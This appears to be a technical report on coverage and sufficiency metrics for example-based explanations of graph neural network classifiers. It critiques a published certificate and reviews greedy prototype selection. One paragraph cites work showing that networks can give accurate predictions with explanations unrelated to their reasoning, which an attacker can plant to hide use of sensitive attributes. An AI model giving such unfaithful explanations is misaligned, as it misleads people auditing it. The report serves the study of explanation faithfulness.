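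The same thing happens with an explanation set if the radius is a quantile of its own nearest distances. In the ten-input example, setting the radius so that nine of the ten inputs fall within it gives a radius of 0.9 and coverage of 90%. If much worse prototypes made every distance ten times as long, the radius would become 9 and coverage would still be 90%. The radius now reflects how close the prototypes are to the inputs, as coverage otherwise would, so it is the number to report. DataEval's adaptive setting is still useful for its intended purpose of finding the images that most need a closer look.

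### Generalised coverage

With a cut-off, a tiny change in distance can change an input's status completely. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, object that ProbCover treats two points as equivalent at 0.99 times the radius and as unconnected at 1.01 times the radius. They replace the cut-off with a similarity s that falls gradually with distance. Each input gets its similarity to the closest example, and generalised coverage is the average:

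generalised coverage = E[ maxₖ s(x, mₖ) ]

s(x, m) = exp( −‖φ(x) − m‖² / (2σ²) )

The second line is the Gaussian similarity they usually use. It is 1 at distance zero and about 0.61 at distance σ, the width. Ordinary coverage is the special case where s is 1 up to the radius and 0 beyond it.

If an input in the ten-input example moved from 0.51 to 0.49, ordinary coverage at radius 0.5 would jump by 10 percentage points. Generalised coverage with a width of 0.5 would rise by about a quarter of a point. But changing the width itself still has a large effect on the result:

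| Radius or width | Coverage with a cut-off | Generalised coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 85% |

The two columns are similar because generalised coverage is a weighted average of the coverage curve over all radii, and the Gaussian similarity gives the most weight to r = σ. Averaging removes the jumps, but a wider similarity still gives more weight to larger radii, where coverage is higher. The result is also harder to interpret, since 64% no longer means that 64% of the inputs are close to an example.

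Bae and colleagues mainly studied which examples a method selects. When they varied the radius for ProbCover on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the resulting classifier varied greatly. Their own method, MaxHerding, selects examples by generalised coverage, and changing the width of its Gaussian similarity function made almost no difference. Three other gradual similarity functions gave similar results.

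They also found that the purity rule often chose a poor radius. With that rule, ProbCover had the best results on TinyImageNet, another image collection, but did much worse than MaxHerding on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yehuda and colleagues had not released their code for the rule, so Bae and colleagues wrote their own. One of ProbCover's authors confirmed that this version was correct, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the poor results.

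In one of their illustrations, 80% of the points form one cluster and 20% form another, and both methods start with an example near the middle of the large cluster. ProbCover takes its second example from the same cluster, just outside the first example's radius, because many points there still count as uncovered. MaxHerding takes its second from the small cluster because it already counts the points around the first example as partly covered. With a larger radius, ProbCover would probably have chosen from the small cluster too.

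These experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers trained on the selected examples. They show that the radius strongly affects selection, but they did not test whether generalised coverage is a better way to judge existing explanation sets.

### Euclidean, angular and edit distance

A radius is meaningful only for a particular measure of distance. Yehuda and colleagues repeated one of their experiments using distances between raw pixel values instead of embeddings and got much lower accuracy. Researchers who use embeddings still have to choose between straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the angle between embeddings.

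Euclidean distance depends on the scale of the embeddings, which can change without affecting the classifier's behaviour. Suppose someone doubles every embedding and halves the linear head's weights. Every input keeps its class scores, but all the distances double. At radius 0.5, coverage in the ten-input example falls from 60% to 30%, the original value at radius 0.25. Halving the embeddings and doubling the weights would instead raise coverage from 60% to 90%, the original value at radius 1.0.

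Saha and Bandyopadhyay describe their measures as invariant to uniform rescaling, but warn in an appendix that rescaling the embeddings or the head can push Euclidean coverage to 0 or 1. These statements can both be true because coverage stays the same only if the radius scales in proportion to the embeddings. A radius set as a quantile of the distances between data points always scales this way. The radius 1/(2L) does so when the head's weights change to compensate. For example, if the embeddings double and the weights halve, L halves and the radius doubles. If the embeddings double and the head stays the same, L and the radius don't change, so coverage can fall even when every input keeps its predicted class.

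For this reason, Saha and Bandyopadhyay use angular distance in practice. They scale each embedding to length 1 and measure the angle between the input and the closest motif, so multiplying all the embeddings by a positive number has no effect. They say that switching from Euclidean to angular distance doesn't change the qualitative conclusions. This is true for embeddings that already have length 1, because the Euclidean distance is then 2 sin(θ/2) for an angle θ, which puts pairs in the same order as the angle does. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 then corresponds to an angle of about 29°.

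The conclusions can change if the embeddings are unscaled. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) are almost 13 apart in a straight line, but the angle between them is zero. A head that receives the unscaled embeddings may give them quite different scores. Angles also depend on where the origin is. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart, but adding 10 to every coordinate reduces the angle to about 5° without changing the straight-line distance.

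Coverage measured on a sample carries over to new inputs about equally well with Euclidean and angular distance. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning*, calculated the VC dimension of balls, which measures how freely a family of shapes can separate points. The higher it is, the more easily the family can fit chance features of a sample. In d-dimensional Euclidean space, the VC dimension is d + 1, whether all balls share one radius or each has its own. On a d-dimensional sphere with angular distance, it is d + 1 for a shared radius below 180° and d + 2 if the radii can vary freely. For some less common distances, it is infinite.

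Edit distance counts changes to the graph itself, so rescaling the network or retraining the classifier does not affect it, although retraining may change which inputs are assigned to the class. A radius of three edits is also easier to picture than a radius of 0.5 in embedding space. But edit distance ignores what the classifier has learned, so two compounds that differ by a long carbon chain are many edits apart even if the classifier disregards the chain. Edit distance is therefore better for judging whether examples look like the inputs, while embedding distance is better for judging whether the classifier represents them alike.

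### Whether the ranking survives a change of radius

Comparing explanation sets doesn't require an exact coverage value if the better set has higher coverage at every plausible radius. Saha and Bandyopadhyay tested this on 4Shapes, a dataset with one class each for stars, lollipops, grids and trees. For each class, they made a good set of five motifs with the correct shape and a bad set of five random networks containing none of the four shapes. They calculated coverage over a range of radii around the one given by their formula, and the good sets had higher coverage at every radius they tried.

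This result rules out a serious failure, in which random graphs would overtake the correct motifs after a small change in radius. But the two sets were about as different as they could be. The correct motifs were consistently closer to the inputs, so their coverage curve lay above that of the random graphs throughout the range. With two competent explainers, one may be much closer to some inputs while the other is moderately close to all of them, and their curves can then cross.

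Suppose a second explanation's nearest distance to each of the ten inputs is 0.45. At radius 0.25, the original explanation covers 30% of the inputs and the second covers none. At 0.5, the original covers 60% and the second covers 100%, so the choice of radius determines which explanation has higher coverage. The margins between real explainers can be narrow enough for this to matter. For the mutagenic class of MUTAG, Saha and Bandyopadhyay report coverage of 0.773 for XGNN and 0.778 for PAGE, an explainer that extracts its motifs from the dataset. The 4Shapes experiment gives no reason to expect that order to hold at other radii.

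Researchers should therefore publish the coverage curve alongside the single coverage value, with the chosen radius marked on it. This only requires sorting the nearest distances, which have already been calculated. If one explainer's curve is above another's at every radius, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of radius. If the curves cross, the reader can see where the ranking changes. The caption should give the distance function, any scaling of the embeddings and the rule that produced the radius. If there is no room for a plot, researchers can instead report the radii at which coverage reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, which are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 in the ten-input example.

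## Does coverage prove that the examples capture the model's reasoning?

An explanation set with high coverage lies near most of a class, but this alone doesn't show that the classifier relies on the set's motifs. Saha and Bandyopadhyay try to address this with a certificate, a computable upper limit on how much of the classifier's scores the motifs leave unexplained. Their radius of 1/(2L) comes from the same proof. The certificate limits how much scores vary among inputs that share a nearest motif, but it doesn't establish that the classifier uses the motifs. At the recommended radius, the coverage figure by itself contributes nothing to the certificate.

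### True and stand-in membership

Saha and Bandyopadhyay start from an ideal record of which motifs the classifier uses for each input. They call this the true membership, M*. In the simplest case, it is a list of zeros and ones, one per motif. Suppose the explanation set for "mutagenic" contains a carbon ring and an NO2 group. A compound that the classifier recognises by its NO2 group alone has the true membership (0, 1), and one that it recognises by both motifs has (1, 1). Fractions can express partial reliance on a motif.

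Nobody can observe M*, because a neural network keeps no record of the motifs it used. Saha and Bandyopadhyay therefore replace it with a stand-in that anyone can calculate from distances:

Mᵣ(x) = the motif nearest to x, if D(x) ≤ r

Mᵣ(x) = "none", if D(x) > r

Coverage is the share of inputs that the stand-in assigns to a motif rather than to "none". The stand-in allows only one motif per input, so it assigns a compound with both a ring and an NO2 group to whichever is closer in embedding space.

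### Sufficiency risk

If the motifs capture what matters to the classifier, an input's membership should be enough to predict its class score. Sufficiency risk measures the error that remains. To calculate it, group the inputs by membership, predict the group's average score for every input in the group, and average the squared errors. With f(x) for the class score and E for an average over the inputs that the classifier assigns to the class:

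SR(M) = E[ ( f(x) − E[f(x) | M(x)] )² ]

This risk equals the average variance of the scores within a group. Suppose four compounds have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the first two are in the ring group and the last two are in the NO2 group, the group averages are 0.85 and 0.65. Every prediction is off by 0.05, and the risk is 0.0025. If 0.9 and 0.6 share one group and 0.8 and 0.7 share the other, both averages are 0.75 and the risk is 0.0125. That is the variance of all four scores together, so this grouping predicts no better than ignoring the motifs.

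The name comes from the term "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some quantity. The risk is zero only if all inputs with the same membership have the same score. Saha and Bandyopadhyay use the group average because no other prediction based on membership has a smaller mean squared error. They considered measures from information theory, such as mutual information, but squared error connects more directly to distances in embedding space.

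"Sufficient" has a different meaning in work on explanations that select part of an input. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies when such explanations can exist for structured data such as graphs and strings. It derives limits on the sufficiency that any explainer could achieve on a given task, and finds that full sufficiency is unachievable on most of the language, protein and molecular datasets examined. These limits don't apply to sufficiency risk, which concerns how scores vary across a class, but they show why a sufficiency figure needs a reference point. A risk of 0.05 could be good or bad, depending on what other explanations, or no explanation, would achieve.

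### From the stand-in to the true membership

A limit on the stand-in's risk is useful only if it also limits the true risk. Saha and Bandyopadhyay's Theorem 1 supplies this link under one condition: the stand-in has to be a noisy copy of the true membership. Formally, M = h(M*, ε), where ε is noise that is independent of the class score once M* is known. Then:

SR(M*) ≤ SR(M)

Random copying errors show why this is plausible, since noise unrelated to the scores can't make the groups better at predicting them. Suppose the true groups are {0.9, 0.8} and {0.7, 0.6}, and someone makes random mistakes when copying the memberships. These mistakes put compounds with different typical scores into the same group. The scores within each group then vary more on average, so the risk rises from 0.0025 towards 0.0125.

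The proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the variation in a group into variation within its subgroups and variation between their averages. Here the subgroups are the inputs with the same true membership:

SR(M) = SR(M*) + E[ Var( E[f(x) | M*(x)] | M(x) ) ]

The added quantity is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. It is zero if the stand-in never groups together inputs whose true memberships predict different scores.

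### The bound and its best radius

To limit the stand-in's risk, Saha and Bandyopadhyay assume that the head is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two embeddings a distance t apart differ by at most L·t. With L = 1, the scores of embeddings 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1. Theorem 2 then treats covered and uncovered inputs separately.

For covered inputs, the proof uses the fact that the variance of a group's scores is at most their mean squared difference from any fixed number, here the motif's own score. An input at distance D from the motif has a score within L·D of the motif's score, so the squared difference is at most L²D².

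The uncovered inputs form one group, and the proof assumes only that their scores lie between 0 and 1. The variance of such scores is at most ¼, which occurs when half of them are 0 and half are 1. Together these limits give the certificate:

SR(Mᵣ) ≤ L²·E[D²; D ≤ r] + ¼·(1 − coverage(r))

E[D²; D ≤ r] is the average of D² over the whole class, counting each uncovered input as zero. In the ten-input example, the six inputs covered at radius 0.5 have squared distances of 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. These add up to 0.40, and dividing by all ten inputs gives 0.04. The four uncovered inputs contribute ¼ × 0.4 = 0.10. With L = 1, the certificate is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14.

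Theorem 3 finds the radius that makes this limit as low as possible. An input adds L²D² to the total if it is covered and ¼ if it is not, before division by the number of inputs. Covering it therefore lowers the certificate when L²D² is less than ¼, or equivalently when D is less than 1/(2L), and raises the certificate when D is greater. The best radius is 1/(2L), wherever the inputs happen to lie. For the ten inputs with L = 1, it is 0.5:

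| Radius | Coverage | From covered inputs | From uncovered inputs | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 0.206 | 0.025 | 0.231 |

The radius is best only in that it gives the lowest certificate. It doesn't mark the point where inputs stop resembling the motif. The head could score the motif 1.0 and an input at a distance of 1/(2L) 0.5, and the input would still count as covered.

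### What the coverage figure contributes

The tests below are calculations made for this report, not published results, so readers should recheck them before relying on them. Searches found no published replies to Saha and Bandyopadhyay's paper.

The paper also gives a coarser version of the certificate that depends on coverage but not on the individual distances. It replaces every covered input's D with the largest value allowed, r:

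SR(Mᵣ) ≤ L²r²·coverage(r) + ¼·(1 − coverage(r))

At r = 1/(2L), L²r² is ¼, so the right-hand side becomes ¼·coverage + ¼·(1 − coverage), which is ¼ at any coverage. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance larger than ¼, so the limit would hold without any motifs. A reader therefore can't conclude anything about the sufficiency risk from coverage at this radius alone, whether it is 60% or 100%.

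All of the improvement comes from the distances inside the radius. Suppose the six covered inputs all lay 0.48 from their nearest motif. Coverage at radius 0.5 would still be 60%, but the certificate would be 0.6 × 0.2304 + 0.10, or about 0.238, compared with 0.14 for the original distances. If all six lay exactly on a motif, the certificate would be 0.10. Coverage of 60% is therefore compatible with any certificate from 0.10 to 0.25.

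At the best radius, the certificate can be written without coverage:

certificate = E[ min( L²D², ¼ ) ]

This is an average squared distance to which each input contributes at most ¼. Saha and Bandyopadhyay's results tables for the three explainers list coverage, greedy gain area, overlap and class score, but not this average, even though it uses distances already calculated for coverage.

Coverage alone can certify something at a smaller radius. In the ten-input example, half of the inputs lie within 0.3 of a motif, so the coarser certificate is 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.17. The coarser certificate is useless at the radius that gives the lowest full certificate, but any smaller radius that covers at least one input improves it.

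### The risk without any motifs

The allowance of ¼ for uncovered inputs is also too large, because no input in the class scores near 0. In a two-class problem, the classifier assigns each input to the class with the higher score, so every input in the class scores between 0.5 and 1. The variance of these scores is therefore at most 1/16. Sufficiency risk can't exceed that variance, so it is at most 1/16 for any explanation set, including an empty one.

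The certificate of 0.14 is more than twice this limit of 1/16. Uncovered inputs alone contribute ¼·(1 − coverage), so the total can be below 1/16 only if coverage exceeds 75% and the covered inputs' distances are small enough. XGNN's coverage on the mutagenic class of MUTAG is 0.773, so the uncovered inputs contribute 0.057, which leaves less than 0.006 for the distances of all the covered inputs.

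With more classes, an input can win with a lower score, so the scores can vary more. If the scores of C classes add up to 1, the winning score is at least 1/C, and its variance is at most (1 − 1/C)²/4. The certificate can improve on this limit only if coverage exceeds 1 − (1 − 1/C)²:

| Number of classes | Largest variance without motifs | Coverage must exceed | Best radius after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
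| 2 | 0.063 | 75% | 0.25/L |
| 3 | 0.111 | 56% | 0.33/L |
| 4 | 0.141 | 44% | 0.375/L |
| 10 | 0.203 | 19% | 0.45/L |

Replacing ¼ in the proof with the largest variance without motifs fixes the problem. For two classes, an uncovered input then adds 1/16, and covering it helps only if L²D² is less than 1/16. The best radius moves from 1/(2L) to 1/(4L). In the ten-input example, this radius is 0.25, which covers 30% of the inputs. The covered inputs contribute 0.006 and the uncovered ones 0.7 × 0.0625, for a total of about 0.050. The result is valid but only a fifth lower than 0.0625. The coarser version has the same flaw as before, because it equals 1/16 at the new radius regardless of coverage.

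The sufficiency risk can also be low regardless of which motifs are chosen. Suppose a classifier gives every input in the class a score between 0.98 and 1. The variance of the scores is at most 0.0001, so the risk is almost zero for any explanation set, even one made of random graphs. Saha and Bandyopadhyay call an explanation with zero true risk optimal. By that definition, if the classifier gave every input the same score, even an empty explanation would be optimal.

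The share of the variance that membership accounts for, 1 − SR(M)/Var(f), is more informative. The better grouping of the four compounds has a risk of 0.0025 against an overall variance of 0.0125, so it accounts for 80% of the variance, while the worse grouping accounts for none. The very confident classifier has hardly any variance to account for, so the share is not very informative there. The share also tends to rise with the number of motifs, reaching 100% if every input has its own, so it needs to be reported with that number.

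### How the value of L changes coverage

L affects both the certificate and the radius. Saha and Bandyopadhyay calculate L as the spectral norm of their classifiers' final linear layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch a distance. However, this layer produces logits, which are unbounded. A further step called softmax normally turns logits into scores between 0 and 1, the range required for the proof's limit of ¼.

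After softmax, a class score changes by at most √2/4, or about 0.354, when the logits move by one unit of distance. The spectral norm is therefore at least 2.8 times as large as L needs to be. Using it keeps the certificate valid but makes the radius 1/(2L) at least 2.8 times smaller than it could be.

Suppose the spectral norm in the ten-input example is 1 and the problem has two classes. The certificate can use L = 1 or L = 0.354, and it can allow ¼ or 1/16 for each uncovered input. All four combinations are valid:

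| L | Allowance for an uncovered input | Best radius | Coverage | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ | 0.50 | 60% | 0.140 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 30% | 0.050 |
| 0.354 | ¼ | 1.41 | 100% | 0.050 |
| 0.354 | 1/16 | 0.71 | 80% | 0.028 |

Every row uses the same classifier, inputs and motifs, but coverage ranges from 30% to 100% because of choices in the proof. The two rows with nearly equal certificates have the lowest and highest coverage. Coverage at the "optimal" radius is therefore not a fixed property of an explanation set.

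The effect can be larger for heads with several layers, where the exact L is hard to calculate. Saha and Bandyopadhyay recommend multiplying the spectral norms of the layers, which gives an upper estimate. They note that the bound stays valid and that only its tightness changes. But doubling L also halves the radius, so raising L from 1 to 2 in the ten-input example would lower coverage from 60% to 30%.

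### Measuring the stand-in's risk directly

The stand-in's risk can also be measured without L. Saha and Bandyopadhyay reject direct estimation because finding E[f(x) | M(x)] would require a high-dimensional regression, which is unstable in small samples and gives no guarantee. This is a reasonable concern when memberships record many motifs or degrees of reliance. But with ten motifs, the stand-in in their certificate sorts the inputs into at most eleven groups, so the regression only requires an average for each group.

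Small groups can still make the result look too good. If a group has only one input, its average equals that input's score, so its error is zero. The usual remedy is to calculate the averages on half of the inputs and measure the squared errors on the other half. If a group has no inputs in the first half, the overall average can serve as its prediction.

This procedure also provides a guarantee. Saha and Bandyopadhyay show that any prediction based on membership has an expected squared error at least as large as the sufficiency risk. The error on the second half therefore overestimates the risk, if anything, apart from sampling error. In a two-class problem, scores and averages both lie between 0.5 and 1, so no squared error exceeds 0.25. With 1,000 inputs in the second half, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives a margin of about 0.01 at 95% confidence. With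 50 inputs the margin is about 0.04, which is large compared with the maximum risk of 0.0625. (The published certificate also needs a margin when its averages come from a sample.)

For a large dataset, the direct measurement is thus likely to be more informative than the certificate, because it uses the actual scores, while the certificate uses the largest differences between them that L allows. But both describe only the stand-in, and Theorem 1 is needed to connect either one to the classifier's reasoning.

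### Predicting a score without using the motif

Theorem 1 requires that the stand-in contain no further information about the score once the true membership is known. Saha and Bandyopadhyay argue that this holds because the stand-in is "constructed solely from embeddings". But the head calculates the score from the embedding too, so the stand-in can contain information about the score that the true membership lacks.

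Suppose a classifier gives two equally common compounds, A and B, scores of 0.95 and 0.55. It responds only to a compound's size and uses neither of the two motifs in the explanation set, a ring and an NO2 group, so both compounds have the true membership (0, 0). The best prediction from this membership is the average score, 0.75. It is off by 0.2 for each compound, so the true sufficiency risk is 0.2² = 0.04.

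Now suppose the two embeddings are 0.4 apart and both motifs lie on the line between them, the ring 0.1 from A and the NO2 group 0.1 from B. The motifs might lie there only because of their sizes. The stand-in assigns A to the ring and B to the NO2 group, so it separates the two scores perfectly and its risk is 0. Under Theorem 1, the stand-in's risk can't be lower than the true risk, but in this example it is lower.

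The certificate fails as well. The scores differ by 0.4 over a distance of 0.4, which is consistent with L = 1. At radius 0.5, both compounds are covered and both nearest distances are 0.1, so the certificate is 0.01, but the true risk is four times as high. Coverage is still 100%, although the classifier uses neither motif.

The algebra in Theorem 1 is correct, but its condition doesn't hold for this stand-in. The condition would hold if the true membership always determined which motif was nearest. It would also hold if the true membership determined the score, but then the true risk would already be zero, which is what the certificate was meant to help establish. No one can check either case on a real classifier, because the true membership can't be observed.

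Work on other kinds of explanation has found a similar gap between getting the output right and describing how the model produced it. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study graph networks that output an explanation with each prediction. They show that many of these networks can predict as accurately as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. They report that an attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of sensitive attributes, and that they can also emerge naturally. They propose a measure of faithfulness that reliably identifies these explanations. Their result concerns explanations built into the network, so it doesn't show how often motifs from a separate explainer have the same problem.

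Testing whether the classifier uses the NO2 group requires changing some inputs, for example by removing the group from compounds that contain it and comparing the scores. Sufficiency risk is measured on unchanged inputs. It can show that compounds near the NO2 group have similar scores, but that similarity might come from their size or any other feature they share.

### The angular certificate

The angular distance that Saha and Bandyopadhyay use in practice needs its own certificate, which their Theorem 5 supplies. With Dθ for the angle to the nearest motif, the theorem replaces D with the straight-line distance between the scaled embeddings, 2 sin(Dθ/2):

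SR ≤ L²·E[ (2 sin(Dθ/2))²; Dθ ≤ rθ ] + ¼·(1 − coverage(rθ))

The best radius follows from the same comparison as before. Covering an input helps as long as L·2 sin(Dθ/2) is less than ½, so:

rθ = 2 arcsin( min{1, 1/(4L)} )

For L = 1, this is about 29°. If L is ¼ or less, the radius is 180° and any motif covers every input.

The proof has a gap. It limits the difference between the scores that the head would give to the scaled embeddings, but the risk on the left-hand side concerns the actual scores, which the head calculates from the original embeddings. The two sets of scores are the same only if the network scales its embeddings to length 1 before passing them to the head. Saha and Bandyopadhyay don't mention this step when they describe their classifiers. For the two synthetic datasets, the network adds up all the node vectors, so larger graphs will tend to have longer embeddings.

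Let the earlier points (1, 1) and (10, 10) be the embeddings of two equally common inputs, with a motif in the same direction. Coverage is 100% and the angular certificate is 0. If the head averages the two coordinates and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the result, the scores are about 0.73 and 1.00. Both inputs belong to the same motif, and the variance of their scores is 0.018, so the stand-in's risk is above the supposed upper limit. This failure is separate from the one in Theorem 1 because it concerns the stand-in's own risk.

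Measuring distance by angle also doesn't make coverage independent of the embeddings' scale when the radius comes from L. If we double the embeddings and halve the weights of a linear head, the scores and angles stay the same, but L falls from 1 to 0.5 and the best radius grows from 29° to 60°. Repeating the change lowers L to 0.25 and raises the radius to 180°, which gives any explanation set 100% coverage.

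If all embeddings, including the motifs', have the same length R, replacing L with L·R solves both problems. The straight-line distance between two embeddings is then R times the distance on the sphere of radius 1, so the limit applies to the actual scores. Doubling the embeddings and halving the weights leaves L·R unchanged. With L = 1 and R = 10, the correct radius is about 2.9° instead of 29°. If the lengths vary, one can either use the straight-line certificate or train the classifier with a step that scales each embedding to length 1 before the head. Theorem 5 then limits the stand-in's risk as stated.

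## How are examples chosen to cover more, and how is coverage shared among them?

For a fixed radius, coverage depends on which examples are in the explanation set. Choosing a few examples that together cover as much as possible is a hard optimisation problem, so most methods approximate the solution by adding one example at a time. The coverage gained at each step also shows how much each example contributes.

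### Prototype selection as a covering problem

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, start from labelled training data and look for a short list of real inputs that summarises each class. By default, every training input is a candidate prototype. Each candidate has a ball of radius r around it, with the same r for all, and a prototype covers the inputs inside its ball. The prototypes for a class should:

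- cover as many inputs of that class as possible
- cover as few inputs of other classes as possible
- be as few as possible.

Without the second aim, this would be the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of balls that together contain every input. The second aim can conflict with full coverage, because some inputs lie so close to another class that any ball containing them also takes in inputs from that class. Bien and Tibshirani therefore let inputs go uncovered at a price, and choose the prototypes that minimise a total penalty:

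penalty = Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ · (number of prototypes)

Each input i has two penalties, which must satisfy these constraints:

(prototypes of i's own class within r of i) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

(prototypes of other classes within r of i) ≤ ηᵢ

ξᵢ is 1 if input i has no prototype of its own class nearby and 0 otherwise, and ηᵢ counts the prototypes of other classes that cover it. Choosing the prototypes is an integer program because each candidate either is or is not a prototype for a class.

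Suppose a candidate's ball contains six uncovered inputs of its own class and two inputs of another class. Adding the candidate lowers the penalty by 6 − 2 − λ, or 4 − λ. A candidate whose ball contains only five uncovered inputs of its own class, but none of other classes, is better because it lowers the penalty by 5 − λ.

Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of training inputs. In any dataset of more than a hundred inputs, a hundred extra prototypes then add a smaller penalty than one uncovered input. The number of prototypes therefore only breaks ties between solutions that do equally well on the first two aims.

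They use the true labels because they want to summarise a dataset. To explain a classifier, one would use its predicted classes instead.

### Rounding and greedy selection

Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Bien and Tibshirani's problem includes set cover as the special case with one class, so they offer two approximate methods.

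The first method lets a candidate be a fraction of a prototype, say 70%, which turns the integer program into a linear program. Standard software can solve this, although it can be slow and take a lot of memory for large datasets. The method then treats each fraction as a probability and draws prototypes at random, so this candidate has a 70% chance of being drawn in each round. It runs up to 2 log n rounds for a class of n inputs and keeps every prototype drawn. If the result breaks a constraint or its penalty exceeds 2 log n times the linear program's, the method starts again.

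The penalty is then at most 2 log n times the lowest possible. This guarantee is loose, since the factor is about 14 for a class of 1,000 inputs. In an earlier version of the work, *Classification by Set Cover*, Bien and Tibshirani (2009) instead made hundreds of separate draws and kept the best. They proved that the expected penalty of a draw exceeds the optimum by at most n/e, where n is now the size of the whole training set. This guarantee is also loose, since n/e is about 37% of the inputs.

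The second method is greedy. At each step it adds the prototype that lowers the penalty most, and it stops when no candidate lowers it further. Bien and Tibshirani prefer this method because it needs less computation, gives the same result every time and puts the prototypes in order. The order helps with explanation because a reader with time for only ten prototypes can look at the first ten.

The radius is the only setting they tune. They suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means classifying held-out training data by the nearest prototype and keeping the radius with the lowest error. They also prefer a single radius for all prototypes, whereas an older method by Priebe and colleagues gives each prototype its own. With separate radii, one large ball can cover a region that contains only one class, even if the inputs there differ in ways a reader would want to see.

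### The handwritten digits

Bien and Tibshirani's main experiment used 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images of handwritten digits from US postal codes. They measured distance in a way that largely ignores stroke thickness and slant, and tried a range of radii. The lowest test error was 2.49%, with 3,372 prototypes, compared with 3.09% when they kept all 7,291 training images as prototypes. They note that the 2.49% is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many results on the same test images.

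The method kept only seven of the 1,005 images of a 1 as prototypes, but 661 of the 731 images of a 2. People write 1 in much the same way, so a few balls cover nearly all of the examples. The first prototype chosen, a 1, covered 986 images of a 1 and wrongly covered four images of other digits. When all balls have the same radius, the number of prototypes therefore shows how varied each class is.

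But 3,372 prototypes are far too many to read. After the first 458, each new prototype covered only itself. These 2,914 images had not been covered before, so the first 458 prototypes covered at most 4,377 images, or 60%. The method raised coverage beyond that by adding the uncovered images as prototypes one at a time. With λ slightly above 1, it would have stopped at 458 prototypes, but Bien and Tibshirani found that test error kept falling as λ decreased, so the best set for classification is much longer than a reader would want.

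The size of the set also depends on the data. On a diabetes dataset, 12 prototypes gave an error of 24.2%, compared with 28.9% for all 512 training inputs. On a dataset of spoken vowels, cross-validation chose such a small radius that all 352 training inputs became prototypes.

### Maximum coverage with a fixed budget

A person explaining a classifier often decides the number of examples, k, in advance. Choosing the k examples that together cover the most inputs is called the maximum coverage problem. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten prototypes from 1,000 candidates.

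Maximum coverage is NP-hard because a fast exact method for it would also solve set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest examples that cover every input. One could raise the budget one example at a time until the chosen examples covered everything, and that budget would be the answer. This argument applies to arbitrary sets of inputs, and particular datasets can be much easier.

The greedy method adds whichever example covers the most uncovered inputs, as GCFExplainer does when it builds its final summary. It isn't always optimal. Suppose six inputs lie on a line at 0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.2, the radius is 0.6 and there are three candidates:

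| Candidate | Position | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0, 0.8, 1.0 |
| C | 1.7 | 1.2, 1.4, 2.2 |

If only two examples can be chosen, greedy selection starts with A, which covers four inputs. Adding B or C then covers only one more, for a total of five, whereas B and C together would have covered all six. Althoff (2025) uses a similar case, in which greedy selection picks A and C although B and C would be best.

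Greedy selection can't do much worse than this, however. Let OPT be the number of inputs that the best k examples cover, and suppose greedy selection has covered c inputs so far. The best k examples must cover at least OPT − c inputs that are still uncovered, so at least one of them covers (OPT − c)/k of these or more. The greedy step adds an example at least as good as that one. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps:

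remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT ≤ OPT/e

Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The guarantee is higher when few examples are chosen, at 75% for two and 65% for ten.

The proof works because coverage has diminishing returns. An example adds at least as much coverage to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. Gionis (2016), in *Algorithmic methods for mining large graphs*, defines submodular functions by this property. Kun (2014), in *When Greedy Algorithms Are Good Enough*, presents the 1 − 1/e guarantee for submodular functions that never fall as the set grows. Lecture slides from Purdue University also list 1 − 1/e as the hardness limit, meaning that under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

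The guarantee is relative to the best set of the same size, drawn from the same candidates at the same radius. If the best ten prototypes cover only 40% of a class, greedy selection may cover as little as 26%. The guarantee doesn't apply to Bien and Tibshirani's penalty, because adding a prototype can make that penalty worse. They report only that their greedy method did not do noticeably worse in practice than the standard one for set cover.

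Diminishing returns also make it possible to check how close a particular selection is to the optimum. After greedy selection has chosen A and B, which cover five inputs, adding C would cover one more and no other candidate would add any. No pair can therefore cover more than 5 + 1 = 6 inputs, so A and B reach at least 83% of the optimum. For a real set of k explanations, the current coverage plus the k largest remaining gains gives the same kind of upper limit. The resulting guarantee is often much tighter than 63%.

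### Facility location

Facility-location selection rewards closeness without a cut-off. Notes from NC State explain the name with customers who each use whichever open facility is most valuable to them. For explanations, the inputs are the customers and the examples are the facilities. With s(i, j) for the similarity between input i and example j, the value of a set S is:

F(S) = Σᵢ max s(i, j) over j in S

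Dividing F by the number of inputs gives Bae and colleagues' generalised coverage, which includes ordinary coverage as a special case. F is submodular. If no similarity is negative, F also never decreases as the set grows, so greedy selection has the same 63% guarantee.

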